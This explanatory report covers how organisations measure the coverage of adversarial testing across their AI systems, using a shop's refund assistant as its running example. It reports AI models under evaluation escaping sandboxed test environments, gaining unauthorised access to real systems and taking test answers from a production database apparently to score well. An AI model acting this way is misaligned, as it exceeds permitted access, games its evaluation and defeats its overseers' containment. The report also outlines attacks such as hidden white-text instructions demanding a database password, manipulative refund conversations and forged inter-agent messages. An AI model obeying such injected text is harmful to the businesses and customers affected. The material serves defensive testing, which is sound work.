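# Measuring coverage of adversarial testing across an organisation's AI systems

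## What a coverage figure for adversarial testing says

Adversarial testing of AI is the deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make an AI system fail, leak data, cause harm or exceed its permissions. An organisation that runs dozens or hundreds of such systems may not have the staff to attack all of them, so its managers want to know how far testing has progressed. One measure is a coverage figure, which is the share of the organisation's AI systems that testers have attacked to a stated standard. An "AI system" here means the full set of components in use: one or more models and their instructions, data sources, tools, permissions and filters.

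Much of the literature uses the term red teaming, which strictly means open-ended adversarial testing in which testers choose and adapt their attacks as they go, but the term is also used more loosely. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which would cover almost any organised test. Experts at a December 2024 workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods but acknowledged that the field has no best practices for it. Two companies that each report red-teaming 80% of their systems may therefore have done quite different work.

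### A refund assistant under attack

An online shop might have a customer-service assistant that can read orders and issue refunds. A language model reads each customer's message along with the shop's refund policy, and may call tools (small programs that, for example, look up an order or send money) before it replies. The policy allows a refund to a gift card already on the customer's account, but a new gift card sent to an outside email address needs prior approval. Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a working version of such a shop in *TACT-Bench*, with 33 tools and a database, and had a simulated customer try to get the new gift card without approval. The simulated customer never sees the policy. In attacks of this kind, it may plead urgency, claim that another agent has already agreed, or demand a manager, and it changes its approach in response to the assistant's replies.

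The assistant passes only if it calls no forbidden tool and the database ends up in the state that the permitted actions alone would produce, regardless of how its replies are worded. An assistant that politely refuses a request but then wrongly issues a gift card fails. So does one that resists the attack but then refuses a permitted refund when the customer gives up and asks for it. Counting both as failures makes sense for a shop, which has to serve people, but the single failure rate then combines thefts with poor service, which a security team would want to see separately.

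A tester could question the model without the shop, which takes less work. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) partly does this. It pairs scenarios from ten customer-service domains with five families of manipulative message and scores only the model's first reply. This makes models easy to compare, but it cannot catch an assistant that refuses at first and then sends the gift card on the sixth message.

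In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much a model's surroundings matter, using GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter open model. They began with 38 harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly. A second model then reworded each request over up to four rounds, and 15 of the 38 (39%) succeeded. Next they put the target model inside a sales-analysis assistant made of six cooperating agents, divided a run into 29 steps, and replayed the 15 successful prompts at every step. The success rate ranged from 13% to 87% depending on the step. Some of these prompts failed inside the assistant, and new attacks there succeeded on requests that had failed against the bare model.

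Those new successes should be discounted somewhat, because the attackers had 29 places to try and five rounds instead of four. The variation across steps is harder to dismiss, since the prompts were the same throughout. The evidence still comes from only one model, set to low reasoning effort, in one assistant.

On this evidence, a test of the model gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on how vulnerable the system is. In the shop, a hard limit inside the refund tool could stop an attack that fools the model, while a tool that accepts any email address could turn a small lapse into a loss. If ten of the shop's assistants run on the same vendor-red-teamed model, the shop still has ten sets of tools and permissions that nobody has attacked. CSET makes the same point about apps that exchange data with a search engine or a weather service. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) complain in *Red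 Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most current practice still covers only the model.

### The two halves of the fraction

Written out, the figure is simple:

coverage = (AI systems tested to the standard) ÷ (AI systems that should be tested)

A coverage figure can change even when the amount of testing doesn't, because both the numerator and the denominator depend on what is counted. Suppose an organisation's list holds 40 AI systems and testers have attacked 30 of them, so coverage is 75%. An audit then finds ten tools that staff adopted without telling anyone, and coverage drops to 30 out of 50, or 60%. In 12 of the 30 tests, the testers tested only the underlying model. Excluding those lowers the figure to 18 out of 50, or 36%. Six of the remaining 18 tests predate a change of model, and excluding them too leaves 12 out of 50, or 24%.

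The denominator also depends on which systems the shop decides should be tested. The shop may reasonably exclude a grammar-correction tool, and every such exclusion raises the percentage.

Organisations' lists of their AI systems are often unreliable. *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (IANS, 2026) reports a survey of 113 chief information security officers, in which 60% of organisations kept a formal register of approved AI tools but only 23% periodically audited or recertified their AI inventory. A register of approved tools also omits unapproved ones. About 71% of the organisations had not yet carried out adversarial testing of their AI systems. The remaining 29% is a share of organisations, not of AI systems, so it is not a coverage figure. It would include a company that has tested only one of its 200 systems.

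### Which systems, which attacks, how hard, how recently

Inventory coverage is the share of AI systems tested to a stated standard. It does not show what the testers did to each system. Attack coverage is the share of a defined list of attack types that they tried against one system. For the refund assistant, one type is a customer who lies, and another is an instruction hidden in a document the assistant reads, such as a scanned returns form. A tester who only plays the lying customer learns nothing about hidden instructions.

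The choice of attack can change the result a lot. The adaptive conversations that Hashemi Rad and colleagues wrote raised the failure rate by an average of 17.53% across six models, compared with four existing attack methods. The rate rose by a further 17.01% when the simulated customer first completed an honest, unrelated request in the same conversation.

Test depth is the effort put into each attack type, in attempts, hours, skill and access. Two employees could record the same attack type as tested after very different amounts of effort. One might spend an afternoon sending the refund assistant a few dozen messages. The other might set up an automated loop and leave it running for a week. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes such a loop, in which an attack model writes the messages, the target answers and a judge model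 scores the answers.

Results also go out of date. According to CSET, a red-teaming exercise captures a model at one moment, and the outcome may differ if the model, its guardrails or the red team's members change. If the shop gives its assistant a new tool for changing delivery addresses in June, a test from March no longer describes the system customers are using. A result is therefore current only if testers obtained it within the required interval and since the last material change, meaning a change to a model, instruction, tool, data source or permission that could alter how the system responds to attack.

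Strength in one of these respects does not make up for weakness in another. An organisation that tested every system last week with a single well-known attack has full inventory coverage and recent results, but it still knows very little about its systems' vulnerabilities.

### Where the idea comes from

Software engineers have measured coverage since the 1960s. Statement coverage is the percentage of a program's statements that run at least once during testing. Branch coverage is the percentage of branches, the routes a program can take at each decision point, that the tests follow. For example, refund code might send any amount over £100 to a manager for approval and then pay. A single test with a £150 refund runs every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is only 50%, because no test has followed the route for refunds of £100 or less.

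*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) defines a coverage measure as a function that takes a program *p*, a specification *s* and a set of tests *t*, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Choosing a threshold *r* turns a measure *M* into a stopping rule, under which testing may stop once *M(p, s, t)* ≥ *r*. A company target of "90% of systems red-teamed" is a rule of this kind. The paper also points out that the measure does not depend on whether the program's outputs were correct. Tests that reach every statement can score 100% even if every output is wrong. Likewise, an AI system counts as covered even if every attack on it succeeded.

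In the 1970s John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart looked for test criteria so thorough that a program which passed would have no errors. Researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion could meet Goodenough and Gerhart's requirements, and settled for practical approximations. AI testing starts from a worse position because nobody can list every message a customer might send to the refund assistant, whereas a compiler can list the statements in a program.

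The practice of hiring people to attack a system comes from security. Majumdar and colleagues trace red teaming from Prussian war games, where red pieces stood for the enemy, through the National Security Agency's teams of the 1980s to the "tiger teams" of the 1990s. Penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a network with its owner's permission, is a related practice that organisations have traditionally run as a periodic manual exercise. Andrew Jaquith, a writer on security metrics, proposed measuring the share of devices that run basic defences such as antivirus software and firewalls. SecAware's *SMotW #29* (2012) gives his expected range as 94% to 98%, with possible cause for concern below 90%. Coverage of adversarial testing is harder to interpret, because whether a system has been "adversarially tested" is less clear-cut than whether a firewall is running.

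Banks contributed the inventory and the independent check. US supervisors issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on model risk generally in 2011, then rescinded both in April 2026, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced them with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which describes validation as evaluating whether a model performs as expected, generally before its first use. Under this guidance, objective experts challenge the developers' work, more rigorously where more depends on the model. The guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover a bank's version of the refund assistant. Validation is also milder than an attack, because most of the borrowers in a credit dataset were not trying to break the model.

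AI red teamers have since adopted the word "coverage" and changed its meaning. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that existing practice suggests the main aim of AI red teaming is a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", a principle practitioners often call coverage. They mean the breadth of the attacks on one system, whereas a security manager probably means the share of systems on a list that have been tested.

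### Who uses the figure

A security chief can use inventory coverage to decide where to send testers next and how much testing to buy. Boards use it more crudely, as a sign of whether management has the problem under control. *Red Teaming Your AI Before Attackers Do*, a blog post from Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor that sells such testing, advises executives heading into a board meeting to ask whether the company is testing "across all AI assets". A percentage is the natural answer. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, internal auditors would generally evaluate whether validation is rigorous and whether staff follow the policy, rather than repeat the validation themselves. For adversarial testing, this means asking for the evidence behind the numerator and checking the list behind the denominator. A regulator might use the figure to decide which organisations to examine more closely,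 provided that they all calculate it the same way.

All of these readers need context alongside the percentage. *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), written for the US standards institute NIST, recommends that an organisation document each measure with its scope, formula, target, supporting evidence and date. It warns that a measure reported without context can lead to unintended consequences or indecision. For example, a board that hears only "75%" cannot tell whether to pay for more testers or for a better list of systems.

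### Coverage and robustness

Coverage describes how much testing has been done, whereas robustness is how well a system holds up under attack. Schroeder and colleagues make a similar distinction between implementation measures, such as the percentage of systems with an approved security plan, and effectiveness measures, which track whether controls achieve their intended results. Inventory coverage is an implementation measure. An organisation could reach 100% coverage by testing all of its assistants, even if it found every one vulnerable and fixed none of them. Another organisation that had tested only a fifth of its assistants might be much safer.

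The two ideas differ partly as a matter of logic, because an attacker needs only one technique that works, so robustness depends on the weakest point. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) expresses this as an inequality, where *R<sub>c</sub>* is the rate at which a system survives the best available attacks of class *c*. If testers try only some classes, the lowest *R<sub>c</sub>* they observe is at least as high as the lowest across all classes, and it overstates robustness unless they happened to include the weakest class. The paper cites results for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. The model survived in only 36% when the attacker was restricted to a single technique, text that imitates the structure of a conversation, so the general attacker, though free to adapt, had not made full use of that technique.

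Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and the same is true of adversarial testing. Coverage can still be useful, because a higher figure could go with more robust systems in at least two ways. Organisations that test more may fix more, provided they act on the findings. Or a system may withstand a hard and varied test, which is some evidence that it would withstand the next attack too, although the coverage figure alone does not show whether it withstood anything. The empirical question is when either link is strong enough for an organisation to infer robustness from coverage, including robustness against attacks its testers did not try. Software researchers have long studied a similar question, whether test suites with higher code coverage find more faults.

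## Listing the organisation's AI systems

To work out inventory coverage, an organisation first needs an inventory, which is a list of its AI systems and their components. AI gets into an organisation when engineers build it, managers buy it, employees sign up for free accounts, or suppliers add it to products the organisation already uses. No single department is likely to know about all of these, so someone has to put the list together, and their choices affect the coverage percentage.

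### What counts as one system

Suppose the online shop's refund assistant has grown into a customer-service product that also changes delivery addresses and recommends goods. A small model sorts incoming messages and a larger one writes the replies. The product contains four agents, which are programs in which a model chooses the next step. One agent routes each customer to one of three specialists, and each specialist can call four tools. The shop could list the product in its inventory as one entry or twelve, depending on what it counts. The last column of the table assumes that testers have attacked only the refund specialist and its four tools.

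| Unit of count | Entries for this product | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 1 | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Model | 2 | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Use case (refunds, deliveries, recommendations) | 3 | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Agent | 4 | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Tool connection | 12 | 4 of 12 (33%) |

The best unit to count depends on what the list is for. A purchasing team may want to count models, because it pays vendors for them. US federal agencies list use cases, which makes sense because the government has to explain what it uses AI for. A security team might prefer to count tool connections, since an attack on the shop does its damage through a tool. But a tester who checks each connection separately could miss an attack that uses several tools. For example, an instruction hidden in a scanned returns form enters through the tool that reads documents and takes effect through the tool that sends money.

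For adversarial testing, the most useful unit to list is the whole system in use, with its components recorded under it. A part of a product should get its own entry when its users, data or permissions differ enough that testers would learn little about it from testing the rest. If the shop gives its telephone staff a version of the assistant that can approve refunds of any size, that version is a second system, even though it runs the same code on the same model.

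The component records matter when systems share parts. If ten assistants run on one vendor's model, all ten entries should link to it, so that all ten are marked as changed when the model changes. The Federal Reserve guidance on bank models similarly describes aggregate risk, which arises when several models rely on the same data, assumptions or methods and could all go wrong together.

The shop has to use the same unit throughout its list, whichever unit it chooses. Suppose it enters its customer-service product twelve times, once per tool connection, and each of its four other AI products once. Testers who attack only those twelve connections can report 75% coverage (12 of 16 entries), even though they have not tested four of the shop's five products.

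### What an entry records

A bare list of names is enough to calculate a percentage, but testers need to know what they are attacking, and an auditor needs to know whether the test still applies. An entry for the refund assistant might look like this:

| Field | Example | What testers or auditors use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service | Approving the test and arranging repairs |
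| Supplier | An outside vendor for the model, the shop for the rest | Finding out who can fix a flaw, and whose consent a test needs |
| Model version | The vendor's exact version label | Attacking the version that customers use |
| Data | Orders, refund policy, scanned returns forms | Finding what could leak and where an attacker could hide instructions |
| Tools | Order lookup, refunds, gift cards, email | Finding what an attack could make the system do |
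| Permissions | Refunds up to £100 without approval | Deciding what counts as a breach and how much it could cost |
| Users | Anyone with a customer account | Deciding which attackers to imitate |
| Last change | June: new tool for delivery addresses | Checking whether the last test is out of date |
| Last test | March: link to the testers' report | Checking what the testers did, and to which version |

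Together, the last two fields in this example show that the March result is no longer current. The model version is the field most likely to be wrong, because a vendor may change a model but keep the same general name.

### Bills of materials

Several of these fields describe components, which the software industry lists in a standard document called a software bill of materials. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* describes it as a nested inventory of the elements that make up an application. The idea comes from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists the parts of a product. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and records of how developers produced them, in a form that programs can read.

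The two main formats are CycloneDX, introduced by the security organisation OWASP, and SPDX, developed under the Linux Foundation. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that organisations often prefer CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities and SPDX for tracking licences and origins. It also describes how a volunteer group extended SPDX to AI. The group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36, most of them optional, because it thought a short list was more likely to be adopted. These fields appeared in SPDX 3.0 in April 2024. For a model, they include its version, licence, architecture, training, evaluation results and known limitations. For a dataset, they include its source, size, preparation, intended use, known biases and any sensitive contents.

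Both formats were designed around components, but testers attack whole systems. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of 50 minimum elements that comes closer to what testers need. Nine of them describe the system as a whole, including its components, the flow of data between them and to outside services, and the date of its latest update. That date could fill the "last change" field. However, the guidance mentions updates to models and other software, so a supplier might not record a new instruction or a wider permission, though either can be a material change.

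The G7 list has no element for the owner inside the organisation that uses the system, for its users or for the date of the last adversarial test. The group also discussed recording how much autonomy a system has but decided against a separate element, partly because different jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently. This gap matters to testers because an assistant that drafts a refund for a person to approve could have the same models, data and tools as one that pays it unprompted. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared its own list of security evidence with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 and found a similar gap, since neither format explicitly covers evidence such as the results of probing a running model.

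In practice, many of the existing fields in an AI bill of materials are empty. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated bills for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models and datasets. They used an OWASP tool that scores each bill out of 100 for completeness. The average score was 54 and the highest was 69. Every bill had the required fields, such as a serial number, but the section on the model's data, limitations and evaluation was on average 20% complete. About 39% of the bills named a dataset.

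Some of these gaps may not be the publishers' fault. The score for one group of fields was 40% for nearly every model, which suggests that the tool could not fill in the rest of the group, whatever the publisher had written. The study also looked at public models, and a paying customer might get better documents by asking the supplier. Even so, a bill of materials that looks complete may contain little beyond a model's name, version and address.

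Few organisations produce these documents. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes the limited adoption to low awareness, immature tools, incompatible standards and the manual work of keeping a bill up to date. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) reports that few tools generate SPDX 3.0 bills automatically. For now, the shop can use a bill of materials to find which of its systems share a model, but it will have to fill in most of the rest of the entry itself.

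### What the standards ask for

Three documents often come up when an organisation designs an AI inventory, and none of them would give it a denominator ready for use.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the institute is now updating, gives the most direct guidance. GOVERN 1.6 calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems, with resources that match the organisation's risk priorities. The accompanying playbook suggests putting a specific person or team in charge and listing every system if possible, or at least the high-risk ones. A good inventory should quickly show, for example, when a model was last refreshed and how many users the organisation's models affect. The playbook refers to "models or systems" throughout, so it doesn't settle which to count. Its examples of what to record include source-code links, contact details and incident response plans, but not the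 date of the last adversarial test.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. NIST's comparison, based on the standard's final draft, matches GOVERN 1.6 with items on data, tools, computing and human resources. These items concern what an AI system needs to run, so they would help the shop fill in an entry more than find a missing one.

Banks have kept model inventories for years. The US guidance letter SR 26-2, which replaced the 2011 letter SR 11-7 in April 2026, calls a comprehensive inventory "common industry practice" and says that an effective one holds enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all the models together. The letter does not cover generative or agentic AI, so a bank could follow it closely and still leave every chatbot off its inventory. The Federal Reserve adds that a bank's own governance should decide on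 suitable controls for tools outside the letter's scope. As of July 2026, regulators had planned but not yet issued a request for information on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

One advantage of the bank guidance for adversarial testing is that its inventory includes models under development as well as those in use. Two AI developers had reason to consider that distinction in the summer of 2026.

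### Systems that were never products

In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its infrastructure. OpenAI (2026) traced the attack to its own models, which it had been testing internally for hacking ability. OpenAI had cut the test environment off from the internet except for a restricted route for installing software, but the models found a way out and took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database, apparently to score well. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks and left off the filters it uses in its products so that it could measure their full ability. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its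 models were breaking out of test environments.

Anthropic, another AI developer, responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The runs took place in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing partner. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

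A list of released products would have left out both research models. It would also have misdescribed the others, because filters are part of an AI system and the copies in the test environment ran without the usual ones. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. If so, the company would have learned little about the version in the test environment from even a thorough test of the public version. Anthropic concludes that evaluation environments increasingly need to meet the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

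A better inventory might not have prevented these incidents. If Anthropic had kept an entry for the test environment, the permissions field would presumably have read "no internet access", because both companies believed this. OpenAI's entry could have described the restrictions correctly, and the models would still have got past them. An entry would have been more useful if it had also recorded who checked the permissions, how and when. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet beforehand among the measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely.

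Most organisations do not train models, but many keep test copies of the systems they build. The shop's developers might have a copy of the refund assistant with its filters switched off and a connection to the live payment account. That copy needs its own entry. A copy that uses invented orders and cannot reach anything outside the test environment could reasonably share the public version's entry. The shop should count the test environment once, however many tests it runs there, or entries from a busy week of testing would outnumber the rest of the inventory.

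### Finding the systems

The simplest way to build the list is self-registration, where staff fill in a form for each AI system they build or use. The form can include the system's owner and purpose, which are hard to work out from technical records. But self-registration depends on people knowing they are using AI and being willing to say so, and a manager who expects to be told to stop has a reason to keep quiet. People also fill in the form once and forget about it, so the register accumulates systems that were switched off long ago.

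Purchasing records can turn up systems that nobody declared, as long as the organisation paid for them under a recognisable name. They do not show free accounts or models that an engineer downloaded at no cost. They are also unreliable for finding AI embedded in bought software. If the shop's helpdesk supplier adds a feature that drafts replies to customers, the contract and the monthly bill may not change.

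Sign-on logs show which applications employees opened through the company's central login. Network logs show which outside services the company's devices contacted, so they can also pick up an employee using a chatbot on a work laptop with a personal account. Neither log covers an employee pasting a customer's complaint into a chatbot on their own phone. AI embedded in helpdesk software is also hard to detect, because the traffic still goes to the software's supplier, whose servers contact the model. Network logs also reveal little about purpose, since twenty people asking a chatbot for recipe ideas and one program sending it customer records may both appear as traffic to the same vendor.

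For systems the organisation's own engineers build, API keys and code are better evidence. An API key is a password that a program uses to call an outside service, and a model vendor's account page will usually list the keys in use and what each one costs. The number of keys may not match the number of systems, because several programs can share a key and one program can use several. A model that runs on the organisation's own computers may need no key. Code scans, which search the organisation's source code for calls to models, can find such models, as well as systems still in development. They also find abandoned experiments, and they miss anything staff built in a supplier's drag-and-drop tool.

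Short-lived agents are hard to list with any of these methods. A program might start an agent to reconcile one day's refunds and shut it down four minutes later, so a weekly check of running systems would almost never catch it. Listing every such agent would be pointless even if it were possible. The shop can instead list the program that launches them, along with the widest permissions it can grant.

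The shop will mostly have to get information about embedded AI from its suppliers. It can ask each supplier whether the product uses a model, what data the model receives and whether the supplier will give notice of changes. A supplier may refuse to disclose some of this. An entry such as "AI feature, model unknown" is still worth having, because the system then counts in the denominator of the coverage figure and testers know where to start asking questions.

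The IANS survey found that few organisations audit their lists regularly. A firm cannot learn from such a survey how many systems it has missed, but it can estimate the number by comparing the results of two discovery methods.

### Estimating how many are missing

Ecologists use a technique called capture–recapture to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, tag them, put them back and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

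The same reasoning applies to AI systems, with a register as the first catch and a scan of network logs as the second. Suppose a firm's register lists 60 systems and the scan finds 50, of which 40 are also on the register.

| | On the register | Not on the register |
|---|---|---|
| Scan found it | 40 | 10 |
| Scan missed it | 20 | *x* |

The firm knows about 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 systems. The unknown *x* is the number of systems on neither list. Among the 60 registered systems, the scan found 40, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of the unregistered ones, then its 50 systems are two thirds of the total:

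total ≈ 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75

So *x* is about 5. With numbers this small, chance also affects the estimate. Chapman's formula, a standard correction for small samples, gives a total of 74.9 systems with a standard error of about 3, so a rough 95% range runs from the 70 systems already known to about 81. The estimated five belong in the denominator, although testers cannot attack them until somebody identifies them.

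The weak point is the assumption that the scan finds registered and unregistered systems equally easily. A ratio θ (theta) shows what happens when it doesn't. Let θ be the odds that the scan finds a registered system, divided by the odds that it finds an unregistered one:

θ = (40 ÷ 20) ÷ (10 ÷ *x*) = *x* ÷ 5

Rearranging gives *x* = 5θ, so the total is 70 + 5θ. If the two methods are independent, θ is 1 and the total is 75. If θ is 3, the total is 85, and the scan found 67% of the registered systems but only 40% of the unregistered ones. If θ is 0.4, the total is 72, because the scan was better at finding unregistered systems than registered ones and missed only two of them.

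In most firms θ is probably above 1, which makes 75 an underestimate. Large, official systems are more likely to be on the register and also produce more network traffic. The people who set up the scan may also have used the register to choose which addresses to search for. But θ can also be below 1, which makes 75 an overestimate. For example, a firm might send all its approved systems through a private gateway that the scan does not cover, while unapproved tools use the open internet, where the scan detects them easily.

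Systems that neither method can detect cause the largest error, and no formula can correct for them using these two lists. Suppose the firm also has 20 bought products with embedded AI that nobody registered and whose traffic looks ordinary. The three counts would still be 60, 50 and 40, so the estimate would still be 75, but the true total would be about 95.

Missed matches push the estimate up. If the register lists a system as "Customer Care Helper" and the scan identifies it only by a server address, an analyst may count it twice. If the analyst missed ten of the 40 matches this way, the firm would think it knew of 80 systems, and the estimate would rise to 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. The two lists must also use the same unit of count and cover the same period, because a system the firm retired between the two dates would look like one the scan missed.

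A third source lets the firm check the assumption. Suppose purchasing records identify 30 AI systems, of which 18 are on both the register and the scan, six are only on the register, three are only on the scan and three are on neither. For these 30, the firm can fill in all four cells of the table, including the one that was previously unknown, and θ is (18 ÷ 6) ÷ (3 ÷ 3) = 3. Applying that value to the whole firm raises the estimate from 75 to 85. Two of the cells contain only three systems each, so this value of θ is very uncertain. It also comes from systems that somebody paid for, and free tools may be harder to find by any method. To learn about free tools, the firm could review one department's work in person and count the AI systems that all three sources missed.

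## Deciding what counts as adequately tested

An inventory gives an organisation the denominator of its coverage figure. The numerator is the number of listed systems that testers have attacked adequately, so the organisation needs a standard that a system can fail to meet. "Red-team every system before launch" would be too weak for the online shop, because a developer could satisfy it by sending the refund assistant a few rude messages. An auditor needs to be able to tell from the testers' report whether a system met the standard.

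A system can be adequately tested and still fail every test, so the inventory should record whether testing was adequate separately from the results.

### Risk tiers

An organisation can group its systems into risk tiers by the harm they could do, and set a testing standard for each tier. A single standard for every system would either waste testers' time on harmless tools or test dangerous ones too little. OWASP uses tiers in its Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a catalogue of 191 testable requirements with three levels. Level 1 is for every AI application, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that face customers or handle personal data, and level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other high-value targets. OWASP recommends aiming for at least level 2 in most production systems.

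AISVS doesn't specify how to assess risk, so the shop needs its own criteria. Three criteria cover how much harm a successful attack could do: the system's permissions, the data it can read, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. A fourth, the system's users, covers who could attack it. Suppose the shop scores each criterion from 1 to 3 and averages the scores. An agent that pays suppliers might score 3 for permissions, 2 for data, 3 for reversibility and 1 for users, because only two accountants use it. Its average of 2.25 puts it in the middle tier, even though an attacker could use it to steal the shop's money.

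A better rule is to take the highest of the three cost scores and then add one, up to the maximum of 3, if outsiders can reach the system. Outsiders include people who never log in but whose documents the system reads. The payment agent then goes into tier 3. So does the refund assistant, which scores 2 on cost because each refund is small, and moves up because anyone with a customer account can attack it. The shop's tiers might look like this:

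| Tier | Examples | Testing required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant that answers staff questions from the published delivery guide | Automated attacks on the production version, which its own developers may run |
| 2 | Public product recommender; internal assistant that reads staff records | Written threat model; every input channel and layer; manual and automated attacks by someone outside the development team |
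| 3 | Refund assistant; supplier-payment agent | Everything in tier 2, plus open-ended red teaming with adaptive attacks, by testers who can see the instructions and tool code and do not report to the system's owner |

Someone other than the system's owner should assign the tier, since a lower one means less work for the owner.

The hardest choice is where to start requiring adaptive attacks, which testers revise in response to the defence they meet. *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance*, apparently a pre-release version of one AISVS chapter, requires a standing set of attack prompts at level 1 but adaptive attacks only at level 3, so an organisation aiming for level 2 under that text could leave out adaptive attacks. That would be a mistake for a refund assistant, given how much the adaptive conversations in *TACT-Bench* raised the failure rate.

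### The threat model and the system under test

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want and how they could get it. For agents, OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends listing every agent, tool, data source and external input, along with the trust boundaries, which are the points where information passes between parties that should not fully trust each other. The shop's threat model might name a customer who wants free gift cards, a stalker who wants someone's address and a fraudster who hides instructions in a returns form.

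The threat model also defines what counts as a failure. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a car dealership's chatbot that a customer persuades to quote a price. The words are harmless in themselves, but the dealership might have to honour the price. A generic set of attack prompts, written to draw out abuse or dangerous information, would probably miss this failure.

OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production, and to send attacks through the system's normal interface so that the test includes its filters. A successful attack on the live refund assistant would pay out real money, so the shop can test a copy that issues fake refunds, as long as the testers record every other difference from the live version.

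Before attacking, testers should check that the controls work on ordinary requests. If the assistant approves a £150 refund for a polite customer who just asks, the approval check is broken, and an attack that gets past it is not evidence that the assistant can be manipulated. For exercises meant to test a model's guardrails, CSET suggests also attacking a version without them. The difference in results shows how much protection the guardrails add. Only results from the guarded version should count towards coverage, because that is the version customers use.

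### Input channels and layers

Besides customers' messages, the assistant also reads returns forms, the output of its tools and messages from other agents, and an attacker could hide an instruction in any of them. The OWASP AI Exchange describes a support ticket containing an instruction to look up the main database password and put it in the reply. The instruction is in white text on a white background, so a person reading the ticket wouldn't see it.

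Documents need their own test because many assistants search a collection for relevant passages before they answer (retrieval-augmented generation). OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to hide an instruction in a document, load the document by the normal route and confirm that the search finds it before checking whether the model obeys. Otherwise a tester might credit the model with resisting an instruction that it never received. Testers should also query the search index directly, using different customers' credentials. If the index returns one customer's order to another, the system has failed even if the model leaves the order out of its answer.

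OWASP AI Exchange divides agent testing into four layers. The examples in this table apply them to the refund assistant:

| Layer | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Model reasoning | Persuade the assistant over many messages that a manager has approved the gift card |
| Tool execution | Send the refund tool a £150 request directly, without going through the model |
| Infrastructure | Look for exposed passwords, and try to make the assistant alter its own logs |
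| Messages between agents | Forge a note from the routing agent saying that it has verified the customer |

Testing tool execution takes little effort and shows whether the refund tool itself enforces the £100 limit. If the tool pays the £150, the limit exists only in the assistant's written instructions, and OWASP AI Exchange warns that such a control is not enforced against injected instructions. If the tool refuses, an attacker who completely fools the model still cannot exceed the limit in one request, although several smaller requests might work.

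A team's choice of software can leave some layers untested without anyone deciding to skip them. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming framework, can run long conversations and score the replies. However, Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* notes that it has no built-in way to run agents, call tools or check whether the wider system enforces its rules. A team that relied on PyRIT alone might run thousands of attacks on the model's reasoning without ever attacking the refund tool.

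### The testers

OWASP AI Exchange says that teams testing agents need expertise in both machine learning and offensive security. A machine-learning specialist may not think to look for an exposed password, and a penetration tester may give up on the model after one refusal. Teams testing systems that search documents also need someone who understands search, since many of these systems' failures come from broken access rules rather than from the model.

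The testers' access and time should match those of the attacker in the threat model. OWASP AI Exchange illustrates this with a hypothetical model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester cannot obtain the model's internal parameters, and probing it from outside produces no harmful errors. A tester with only an afternoon would stop there and report that the system had passed. But the risk analysis assumes an attacker with machine-learning experience and several days, so the tester trains a substitute model on horse photographs and finds images that fool it. Some of these images also fool the real model, and one would cause unacceptable harm.

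Giving testers more access than an attacker has can also be useful, since testers who can read the assistant's instructions do not have to spend two days guessing them. The report should state what access they had, because an attack that depended on reading the instructions is less worrying than one any customer could try.

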